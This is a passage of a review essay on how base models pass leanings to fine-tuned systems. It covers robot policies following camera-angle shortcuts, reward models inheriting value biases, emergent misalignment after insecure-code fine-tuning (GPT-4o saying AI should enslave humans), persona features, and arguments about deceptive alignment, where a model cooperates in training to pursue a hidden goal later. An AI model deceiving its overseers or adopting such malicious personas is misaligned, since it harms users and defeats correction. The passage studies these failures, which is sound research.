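Before the correction, π0 and π0.5 almost always followed the camera, while SmolVLA never did. But SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of crossed attempts, so it usually failed without going for the wrong bowl. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, this is closer to a capability failure than to a wrong goal.

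These policies differ in size and design as well as backbone, so Gerigk and colleagues tested the effect of the backbone alone by building versions of SmolVLA with other vision-language models. The version with PaliGemma, the backbone of π0, was the most prone to the shortcut. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average score on general benchmarks, but the version built on it also had a high shortcut rate and a low success rate, so choosing a backbone by its benchmark scores would not have avoided the shortcut.

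Besides the backbone, earlier training of the action module, the part that produces movements, also mattered. SmolVLA's action module had already trained on other robot data, while SmolVLA-VLM has the same backbone but starts this module from random weights. SmolVLA-VLM's shortcut rate was 17%. SmolVLA-V1, with an older backbone, had a rate of 45%, but the standard deviations across runs were 28 and 26 points, so the rates do not clearly differ. In a second simulator, the cue was a brown or white background. SmolVLA-VLM and SmolVLA-V1 both followed it in every crossed attempt and SmolVLA in none, so the earlier training on robot actions accounted for the whole difference between SmolVLA and SmolVLA-VLM in that simulator.

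A test with a physical robot showed a larger difference between SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1. The robot had to place a cup on the left or right, and in training the side correlated with the cup's colour and the presence of a blue towel. In crossed attempts, SmolVLA followed these cues 27.5% of the time and SmolVLA-V1 100% of the time, though the experimenters trained each policy only once.

### Measuring the shortcut inside the policy

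Gerigk and colleagues also looked for a sign of the shortcut in the policies' representations. They took the list of numbers *h* from which a policy computes its movement and averaged it over the training images for each of the two familiar combinations. For a crossed input *x*, one of these averages, *c*_task, has the same instruction, and the other, *c*_cue, has the same camera angle. The action margin compares the distances to them:

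*m*(*x*) = (‖*h*(*x*) − *c*_task‖ − ‖*h*(*x*) − *c*_cue‖) / ‖*c*_task − *c*_cue‖

Suppose the representation has only two numbers, with *c*_task at (0, 0) and *c*_cue at (10, 0). A crossed input at (8, 0) is 8 from *c*_task and 2 from *c*_cue, so its margin is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. This indicates that the policy is about to act much as it did in training for that camera angle. An input at (1, 0) has a margin of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which indicates that the policy is following the instruction. The margin always lies between −1 and 1.

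Across 21 combinations of seven policies and three levels of camera difference, the average margin and the shortcut rate had a Kendall correlation of 0.83. Without ties, this would mean that in about 92% of pairs of combinations, the one with the higher margin also had the higher shortcut rate.

Testers can measure the action margin without running the robot, because they need only the first image of each demonstration. But it describes the policy after fine-tuning, and testers have to know the cue to construct the crossed inputs. They can't calculate it from the backbone alone before choosing the task.

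To find out where the shortcut enters, the experimenters used attention knockout. They stopped the part of the network that computes movements from reading one source, such as the image or the instruction, at one layer at a time, and measured the margin again. If blocking the image lowers the margin from 0.6 to 0.2, for example, the image was pushing the policy towards the cue at that layer. In the three policies whose layers they plotted (π0, SmolVLA-V1 and SmolVLA), the image pushed towards the cue in the early layers. In later layers, the instruction moved SmolVLA's representation back towards the right task, but in the policies prone to the shortcut this correction was weak or went the wrong way.

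The corrective method, task scrubbing, follows from this result. During fine-tuning, a small classifier is trained to identify the task from the image features, while the visual part of the policy is trained to make the classifier fail. This keeps changing the visual signs of the task, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide. For π0, the shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0% and crossed success rose from 0% to 48%, with almost no loss on the familiar combinations. The method worked less well for π0.5, whose average success on familiar combinations fell by 21 points. One of its three runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%.

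After scrubbing, a new probe could still identify the task from the image features, so the cue was still encoded, but most of the policies no longer used it. The method needs only task labels, not a description of the cue. However, Gerigk and colleagues chose each policy's correction strength partly from its results on crossed inputs, and a developer who didn't suspect the camera angle wouldn't have those results. They also tested only two tasks at a time.

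### An inherited susceptibility or an inherited cue

The robots learned the association between camera angle and bowl from the demonstrations, not from the backbone. Some backbones made the policy more likely to adopt this association, which is an inherited susceptibility. A base model passes on the cue itself when the finished system responds to it without having learned to do so from its fine-tuning data, as with the classifiers that Salman and colleagues misled with a yellow square.

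The remedies differ accordingly. Filming both tasks from both angles would make the camera angle useless as a cue, however susceptible the backbone. To remove an inherited cue, the developer has to add examples that contradict it. An inspector also has to look for different things. Any backbone that processes images will register a change of camera angle, so finding this feature would not have distinguished SmolVLA's backbone from the others. The relevant difference was how strongly later layers responded to language.

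Robot data often contain opportunities for such shortcuts. The simulated tasks came from LIBERO, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) trained a classifier to guess the instruction from one randomly chosen video frame and found that in LIBERO the image alone was enough. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) explains the consequence with Bayes' rule. For an image *o*, an instruction *l* and an action *a*,

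*P*(*a* | *o*, *l*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *o*) *P*(*l* | *a*, *o*)

If each scene in the training data comes with only one instruction, the last factor is 1 for every demonstrated action. The instruction adds nothing to what the image predicts, so nothing in training pushes the policy to use it. According to the paper, fine-tuning on data with so little variety in language may also weaken the policy's inherited language ability.

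In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) traced an inherited difference to a particular stage of training. They swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where the robot's gripper first closed. Five of six VLAs almost always went to where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. π0.5 has the same backbone and final fine-tuning data as π0 and π0-FAST.

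The difference came from the stage in between, a general pretraining on robot data. In the original backbone, the internal representation of an object's name drew on the part of the image where the object now was. After the robot pretraining, but before the final fine-tuning, this was still true of π0.5 but no longer of the other two. The three policies had different pretraining, so we can't tell from the comparison which part of it preserved the ability. Still, it shows that policies with the same backbone and final data can differ because of what they learned in the middle stage.

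Zhang and colleagues then tested whether π0.5 used this ability. Its instruction can affect the movement through the image features or directly. By a stricter count, the unaltered policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The policy could locate the object, but the instruction also triggered a movement to the object's old place. With the objects in their original places, the policy with the direct route blocked still reached the right one in 199 of 200 attempts, so ordinary tests would not have exposed this conflict.

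This is close to the case of an arm that identifies both bowls correctly and still goes to the wrong one, where even the narrow reading of "goal" would apply. The match is imperfect because the policy's attention to the right part of the image is only indirect evidence that it has identified the object. For one item, a bottle of barbecue sauce, even that evidence was missing, and strengthening the route through the image did not help. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports the general pattern in the robot policies it examines, where a probe can recover the newly requested target from the representation, yet the arm often goes to the old target.

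In a contrasting case, the cue itself comes from the base model. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, studied a simulated household robot that recognised objects with a CLIP encoder. Printed words in the scene led the robot to select the wrong object in 67.8% of 59 episodes, and in some of these it carried the object to its destination. The encoder's weights were frozen, so its response to text must have come from CLIP's own training.

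The case is less worrying than it sounds. The robot's standard vision system does not respond to printed text, and Iranmanesh and Liu changed it so that CLIP could override it. They also selected the 59 episodes, out of 1,199, because they could attribute a failure in each to the text, so the rate does not apply to household robots in general. On the narrow reading, the robot also had the right goal, because better perception would have corrected the fault.

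### Keys that open nothing

Language-model agents get most of their knowledge from pretraining, so their choices could reflect associations that agent training never rewarded. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a possible example in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave the model a maze as a grid of text symbols and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time.

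When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The experimenters then removed the door but left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%. Only 2.8% of its moves were suboptimal, but 75% of those took it towards the key.

A third maze had two equally short routes, one with a key on it. Although the agent didn't need the key, it picked it up in 67.3% of runs. An agent with no preference for keys would be expected to do so in about 50% of runs, assuming it had no other reason to favour that side of the maze. Reflecting or rotating ordinary mazes had made no significant difference to the agent's performance, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it for this maze. The agent also reached the goal somewhat less often with the key present (71.4% of runs) than in the same maze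 without it (75.5%).

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the task in the prompt was competing with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. If so, pretraining would have given the agent a small goal of its own. A simpler explanation is that the agent may have been over-applying an instruction. The prompt described how keys and doors work and emphasized that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. The agent received this description even in mazes without a door.

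Removing the description of keys and doors from the prompt, or keeping it but giving the useful object a meaningless name, would help to separate the explanations. If the attraction disappears without the description, the prompt is probably responsible. If it disappears when only the name changes, the association with keys is the more likely cause. Experimenters would still have to compare models with different training histories to find out which stage of training the association came from.

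In the keys-and-chests experiment, the agents were attracted to useless keys because keys had always been useful in training. The cause of GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to them is a guess, and an agent can also make wrong moves because it represents the maze incorrectly. In ordinary mazes without keys, Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct where the model represented itself and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. The researchers did not repeat this analysis for the useless keys.

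### Training on the situations that separate two goals

If a wrong goal persists because training never penalised it, the developer needs situations in which the wrong goal leads to a poor result. These can be so rare that they hardly affect the agent's average reward. The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose is to stop judging the agent by its average. They use its regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level θ and the reward *V* that the agent's policy π earns there:

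*G*(π; θ) = max over π′ of *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ)

Minimax-regret training aims to minimize a policy's largest regret on any level. Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner of the maze in 99% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, but its regret can be 1 on a level with the cheese elsewhere. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly on each one, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is 0. Training that gets within ε of this leaves a regret of at most ε on every level. This bound is the core of the proof, and it holds however often the cheese is out of the corner after training.

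In practice, a second program, the adversary, estimates the agent's regret on many levels, keeps those with the highest estimates, and gives them to the agent more often. The developer doesn't have to know the proxy in advance. If the mouse ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner produce high regret, so the adversary selects them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared regret-based training with ordinary training on three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and ordinary training produced mice that ran to the corner unless at least about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods avoided this fault at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. In a second maze, the cheese was usually on a dish, and ordinary training needed only about 1% of levels with the cheese and dish apart to keep the mice from learning to go to the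 dish instead. The share of exceptions that ordinary training required therefore varied about tenfold between two similar tasks, which makes it hard for a developer to know how many are enough.

The third maze, a version of keys and chests, exposed a weakness in how the adversary estimated regret. The best possible reward on a level is not normally known, so the adversary used the highest reward the agent had ever earned there. On levels with many keys and few chests, an agent rarely earns a high reward by chance. The adversary therefore underestimated the agent's regret on these levels and selected too few of them, although they would have corrected the agent. As a result, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. When the experimenters gave the same method the true best reward, it avoided the fault at every nonzero share of exceptions they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

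When the original levels contained no exceptions, the adversary could succeed only by creating them, for instance by moving the cheese. This is feasible in a simulator but may not be in a hospital or a warehouse. The agents in these experiments also had no earlier training, so they had no inherited goal to unlearn. Brown and Young's model suggests that the method could weaken an inherited goal, since unrewarded objects lose value when they appear beside the real goal, but nobody in these studies has tested the method on agents that have one.

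The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual situations. This is easy to guarantee for a mouse and a piece of cheese, but developers of language models often rely on a reward model instead. If the reward model also relies on a shortcut, the adversary will search for situations in which the agent falls short of the wrong standard.

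## Reward models and language models that keep leanings of their base model

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. If the language model already favors some values over others, the reward model can keep that leaning and reward it in the next model they train.

### From base model to training objective

The last layer of a language model gives a probability for every possible next word. To make a reward model, a developer replaces this layer with one that outputs a single number, the score *r*(*x*, *y*) of an answer *y* to a question *x*. The rest of the network starts from its existing weights. People then compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the model assigns to their choices:

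*P*(*y*₁ is better than *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

If the preference pairs rarely set one value against another, they provide little training signal to change how the model ranks the two. Fine-tuning on X-rays without letters left the weight on letters unchanged for much the same reason.

Next, the developer trains a language model to produce answers with high scores while staying close to its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this training:

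π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*

Here π₀ is the probability of the answer before training, β sets how much the scores count, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the language model is equally likely to answer "love" and "freedom", and the reward model scores "freedom" one point higher. If β is 1, training makes "freedom" 2.7 times as likely as "love", or 73% against 27%. If β is 3, the probability of "freedom" rises to 95%. A base model's leaning can therefore affect the trained model through both π₀ and *r*. Keeping the trained model close to its starting point does not correct the scores.

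### Love and freedom

In an earlier study, Christian and other researchers examined two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human preferences. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

To find out how general this was, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, on 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing in the world and half for the worst, in varying words. The researchers ranked the models' scores for words from a dictionary that psychologists had validated. The dictionary separates agency words, about individual achievement ("success", "skills"), from communion words, about relationships ("love", "friends").

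Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing in the world. The reversal matters because a model that merely gave high scores to the word "love" would have done so for both questions. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings were normally distributed, a random ranking from the higher group would be above a random one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

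The leaning is also relative, because both groups of models put more communion words than agency words at the top. Among the ten highest-scoring entries in the whole vocabulary, Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second dictionary covered five moral concerns. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question was about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group ranked the words higher on both questions, so these differences seem to reflect the words themselves more than the values.

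The ten models alone can't show that the base model is responsible, because size could also explain the split. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions.

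They also turned the training formula around. For any two language models, one can calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second, which depends on log(*q*/*p*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two models give to a word. Used alone, this ratio is largest for junk that neither model would ever say, so they weighted it:

score = ½(*p* + *q*)(log *q* − log *p*)

A word whose probability falls from 60% to 10% scores −0.63, while a junk string whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a million scores only 0.000007. In the comparison from Gemma to Llama, the highest-scoring word was "Freedom", and the lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned models from the two families, and the gap nearly always grew with model size.

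### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. Every 1,000 steps, they scored the entire vocabulary as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models' scores was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, and stayed about the same for the remaining 5,600. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "families", but not enough to close the gap.

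Further runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The gap shrank with more data, and mitigating it seemed to require about 100,000 pairs. This threshold comes from a handful of runs on one pair of base models. The researchers trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed, so full fine-tuning might have removed more of the leaning.

Two results suggest that 100,000 pairs will not always be enough. First, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not shrink during training on the 77,000 pairs, and if anything grew. It also persisted in the largest run. Second, reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs still showed a striking gap between Llama and Gemma. That team's method deliberately preserves the base model's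 ability to generate text and may also preserve its leanings, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary training.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological model of polite speech to track how language models weigh competing values. It reports that the choice of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback data or training method. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, regardless of their training data.

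Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Value Drifts*. They tracked the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during fine-tuning, and concluded that the first stage, training on example answers, largely sets a model's values. Training one small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised that probability by only 0.01 and raised its probability of supporting immigration by 0.15.

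But Bhatia and colleagues also found that the next stage, preference training, usually changed these opinions only slightly. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers created pairs whose answers differed in values, preference training could change the model's opinions. This would explain why reward models, which learn from the same sort of pairs, keep their leanings. The two studies are compatible if fine-tuning determines the values that its data address and leaves the others mostly unchanged.

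### When a leaning is an error

Christian and colleagues name no correct ranking of freedom and love, and a developer might want either ranking, so preferring freedom to love is not a mistake in the way that taking grass for a cow is. Their experiment does imply one standard, which is that a reward model should represent the people who compared the answers. If two models trained on the same people's comparisons disagree, at least one of them misrepresents those people, though the comparisons may not reveal which.

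Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did name standards. One is that a correct answer should beat an incorrect one however long it is. Another concerns answers that begin with an admission of uncertainty, where the scores should follow the order

correct ≥ correct but unsure ≥ incorrect but unsure ≥ incorrect

All five reward models tested preferred a confident wrong answer to an unsure wrong one, the reverse of the intended order. When the correct answer included an expression of doubt, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. An older model rewarded long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, probably because their developers had overcorrected.

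These are errors, but Fein and colleagues don't show that the models inherited them. Three of the five models came from one training pipeline applied to different base models, and the direction and size of the length bias varied between architectures. To correct a bias, the researchers found the direction **p** that separates, say, unsure from confident answers in the representation **h**, and removed it:

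**h**′ = **h** − (**p**·**h**)**p**

This correction reduced the biases for length, confidence and answer position. Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and a preference for the style of particular language models were harder to reduce. It is unknown whether the same correction would reduce a leaning towards agency or communion.

The evidence on leanings also comes mostly from one-word answers, though Christian's earlier study searched for high-scoring text and found similar patterns in answers of several words. More importantly, Christian and colleagues did not train any language model against their reward models. They infer the effect on finished systems from the highest-scoring words. That inference follows from the formula above, but the formula describes ideal training.

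### Narrow training, broad misconduct

A base model can also contain tendencies that stay hidden until fine-tuning brings them out. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model.

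Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The code itself therefore can't fully explain the effect, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the code makes the difference.

The effect also appears in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers in Llama-3.3-70B from 0 to 40.7%.

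Betley and colleagues describe the misconduct as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. They are right on a narrow reading of "goal", because a model that gives bad advice about everything is not steering towards any outcome. The case is still relevant to inheritance because the coding data contained no opinions about enslaving humans.

### Personas in the base model

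In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's internal representation as a sum of a few active features out of a large set, here 2.1 million. After training it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, they compared each feature's average activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.

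An increase alone doesn't show that a feature causes anything. To test this, they steered the model, adding a multiple α of the feature's direction **d** to the representation at every word:

**h**′ = **h** + α**d**

Ten features had the strongest effects. Wang and colleagues named the most powerful one the "toxic persona", and it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

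Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during pretraining. Imitating a malicious speaker more strongly makes bad advice more probable, which reduces the error on the fine-tuning examples, but it also affects answers on other subjects, because the malicious speaker has opinions about those too. A calculation with invented numbers shows how few examples might be enough. Suppose a model gives 1% probability to the speaker being malicious, and a malicious speaker writes insecure code half the time, while an honest one does so 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one insecure answer raises the probability of malice to 34%, and two raise it to 96%. If the user asked for insecure code, an honest speaker would write it too, so the answer would be no evidence of malice. This matches what happened with the requests for teaching material.

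*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning, besides selecting a darker persona, may also damage the model's ability to keep different personas apart.

### How far back the features go

Good evidence shows that these features exist before the harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues could use them to steer the original GPT-4o. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found a similar structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without using any misaligned model. Nadaf had the model read identical answers twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the same speaker was described as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference between the two representations reflected only how the speaker had been described. The main directions of this difference overlapped across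 four unrelated subjects about 657 times as much as random directions would.

Nadaf then removed these directions from the representation throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, the model with the directions removed also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour it was trained on, so it may have given no misaligned answers because it learned little from the bad examples.

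It is harder to show that the features come from pretraining. GPT-4o and Nadaf's model had both been through instruction training, which could have created or reshaped the features, and Nadaf leaves their origin open. Wang and colleagues say only that the model "may" learn such personas in pretraining, though their features do respond to pretraining text. The training data for the four models that Vetter and colleagues studied is undisclosed, so they searched a million web documents instead for text that activated the models' harmful features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. The features respond to these documents but did not necessarily come from them.

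Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen coding model that had never had instruction training, and it too became broadly misaligned. Because the model answered everything with code, they had to put their questions inside a programming task, which made it harder to distinguish insecure code from misaligned opinions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a pretrained model's internal activity on a test question could predict how aligned its answer would be after harmful fine-tuning. This is consistent with the fine-tuned model inheriting leanings from the pretrained one, but the activity might only show which questions tend to get bad answers from any model.

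### Changing the pretraining text

The most direct test is to change the pretraining and see what the finished model does. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. They varied only the text about AI systems, either filtering it out or adding synthetic documents in which AIs behaved well or badly. The added documents made up about 1% of the total. Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The table shows how often the pretrained models chose the misaligned action when told they were an AI assistant. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

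| Pretraining text | Covered questions (%) | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of good AI added | 9 | 6 |

All the models then went through the same further training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on text about good AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This result provides the causal evidence that the studies of leanings lack, because the difference between the finished models comes from a known difference in pretraining.

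The stories of bad AI had a less lasting effect. After the further training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a clear concept of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to suppress. A fault in a base model can therefore help prevent the same fault in the finished model, which a simple account of inheritance would not predict. The tests were simple choices between two options, so they are weak evidence of how a model would act over a long task. Each version came from a single training run.

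### The case that pretraining protects

If a base model can pass on good behaviour, inheritance may be more of a safeguard than a danger. Wheaton uses this idea in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* to argue that deceptive alignment is unlikely. In deceptive alignment, a model with a wrong goal cooperates during training so that it can pursue that goal later, when nobody is correcting it. Such a model needs a goal that extends beyond the current training episode, and it needs to know what its developers want and that it is in training. Wheaton argues that the outcome depends on the order in which these properties develop. A model that acquires a goal before it understands what its developers want will acquire some proxy, and may later learn to hide it. If it understands what they want first, training only has to direct it towards something it already represents.

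Wheaton starts from the premise that pretraining supplies this understanding. A model that has read much of the internet has concepts of following instructions and respecting ethical limits before it pursues anything. Misaligned models recover quickly, which supports this premise. Wang and colleagues almost completely re-aligned their insecure-code model with about 120 examples of secure code, which would be surprising if the model had to learn good conduct from scratch.

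Critics ask how well a model must understand what people want, since a rough idea of it is itself a proxy. Wheaton answers that a model pursuing its best idea of the intended goal has no separate goal to hide, and that training can improve the idea whenever it leads to a mistake. This is a good answer about deception, but it does not address leanings inherited from the base model. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma start with different ideas of what is good, and training on 77,000 comparisons did not bring them into agreement.

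The next premise is that pretraining produces neither long-term goals nor awareness of being in training. Pretraining scores each predicted word separately, so a model gains nothing by doing worse on one word to do better later. Most internet text also isn't about the model's own situation. Deception needs both properties, so a slight increase in only one would bring no benefit for training to reinforce.

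A model could still acquire awareness for reasons unrelated to deception. Tice and colleagues' filter removed 9.3% of their pretraining data as text about AI or hostile non-human minds, and this text affected how the models expected an AI assistant to act. Knowing how AIs behave differs from knowing that one is an AI in training, but the gap is smaller when developers tell a model that it is an AI assistant, as they commonly do.

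*Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment* argues for the opposite order, that a model will probably learn about its training process before its goal is fully correct. This is because improvements to a proxy soon bring diminishing returns, while a better understanding of the world stays useful. The disagreement depends on whether a language model has a proxy goal when fine-tuning starts. Wheaton thinks it has at most the goal of predicting the next word. The persona experiments suggest a third possibility, that it has no settled goal of its own but can imitate characters who do.

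Wheaton also argues that training will correct a proxy goal that leads to different behaviour from the intended goal. A model has reason to deceive only if openly pursuing its goal would sometimes earn less reward, so the training data must contain cases where the two goals lead to different behaviour. In those cases, an honest model with the wrong goal would earn less reward, and training would push it towards the intended one. A proxy that never led to different behaviour would have to match the intended goal over a huge variety of tasks.

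This depends on how common the separating cases are and whether the reward is right in them. The mice that ran to the corner showed that the first condition matters. If the reward model prefers confident answers to correct but hesitant ones, the separating cases will teach confidence. Wheaton considers models that exploit faults in the reward a different danger and sets them aside. A model may also represent what people want without using it, as BERT did with who followed whom.

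The last premise is that long-term goals develop late, because training rewards only what happens within an episode and developers start with short tasks. That would leave time to correct the goal first. This is plausible, but developers want systems that can carry out long projects, and the delay helps only if the earlier corrections work. One critic judged one of the conditions fairly likely to favour deception, another perhaps unlikely to, and a third impossible to estimate, and concluded that the overall chance was probably above 1%.

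Even if Wheaton is right about deception, a model can have a leaning or slip into a harmful persona without a long-term plan or awareness of its training. GPT-4o had learned a great deal about what people want, but training it on 6,000 pieces of insecure code still changed its behavior. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on stories of good AI did not prevent emergent misalignment.

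## How a shared base model links the failures of many systems

In 2021, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues wrote that all models adapted from a foundation model inherit its defects. This could mean only that many systems share a flaw, such as a sensitivity to printed text in the products of the hospital supplier, the farming company and the warehouse operator. Those products never process the same picture, so no single person or parcel is affected by the flaw in all three.

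A stronger claim is that systems sharing a base model fail on the same cases. If five suppliers sold X-ray programs built on the same encoder, all five could give a healthy patient the same wrong diagnosis because of letters on the X-ray, and a second opinion from another of these programs would not catch the error.

Systems can fail on the same cases and still do different things, and their failures could amount to a shared wrong goal only if they produce the same wrong behavior. Suppose one firm's robot demonstrations paired a camera angle with the red bowl, and another firm's paired the same angle with the blue bowl. Both robots might follow the angle and ignore their instructions in the same scenes, but they would go to different bowls.

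### How many models share a base

Developers make most open language models from earlier ones (Ritch, 2026, in *Spanner*). Ritch counts 3,265,679 models of all kinds on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, on 23 November 2026. In August, Hugging Face reported 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compares this figure with Alibaba's own claim of more than 300,000. According to Constellation Research, the same Hugging Face report counted 82,506 models derived from Google's and found that 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day.

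Qwen's derivatives are therefore only about 5% of everything on the site. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives a much higher figure, 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. It counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, made from about 1,500 leading language models. Qwen therefore dominates new derivatives of leading language models, but not open models in general.

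Qwen is also a family of many base models, which may not all have the same flaws. *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table on Hugging Face, lists 134,553 derivatives of 271 Qwen base models, an average of about 500 per base model. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, has 38,823 derivatives of only 17 base models, or about 2,300 each. About 70% of the Qwen derivatives are adapters, such as those made with LoRA.

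Models fine-tuned from the same parent can also become similar through the fine-tuning itself. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models and compared their descriptions, such as licence, language and task. On average, the descriptions of two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than those of a parent and its child. This suggests that developers tend to change a base model in similar ways, although the study did not compare the models' behaviour. If they do, the fine-tuned models could share a fault that their parent never had.

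Records of which model was derived from which are unreliable, so Ritch devised a way to check them from the weights. The method measures the distance between two models as an angle, from 0 for equivalent models to about 1.57 radians (a right angle) for unrelated ones. A hundred steps of fine-tuning moved one model by only 0.018. A published test set listed one Nvidia model as a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, but the distance between them was 1.567, and the Nvidia model's documentation lists a different parent.

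### When every system fails the same person

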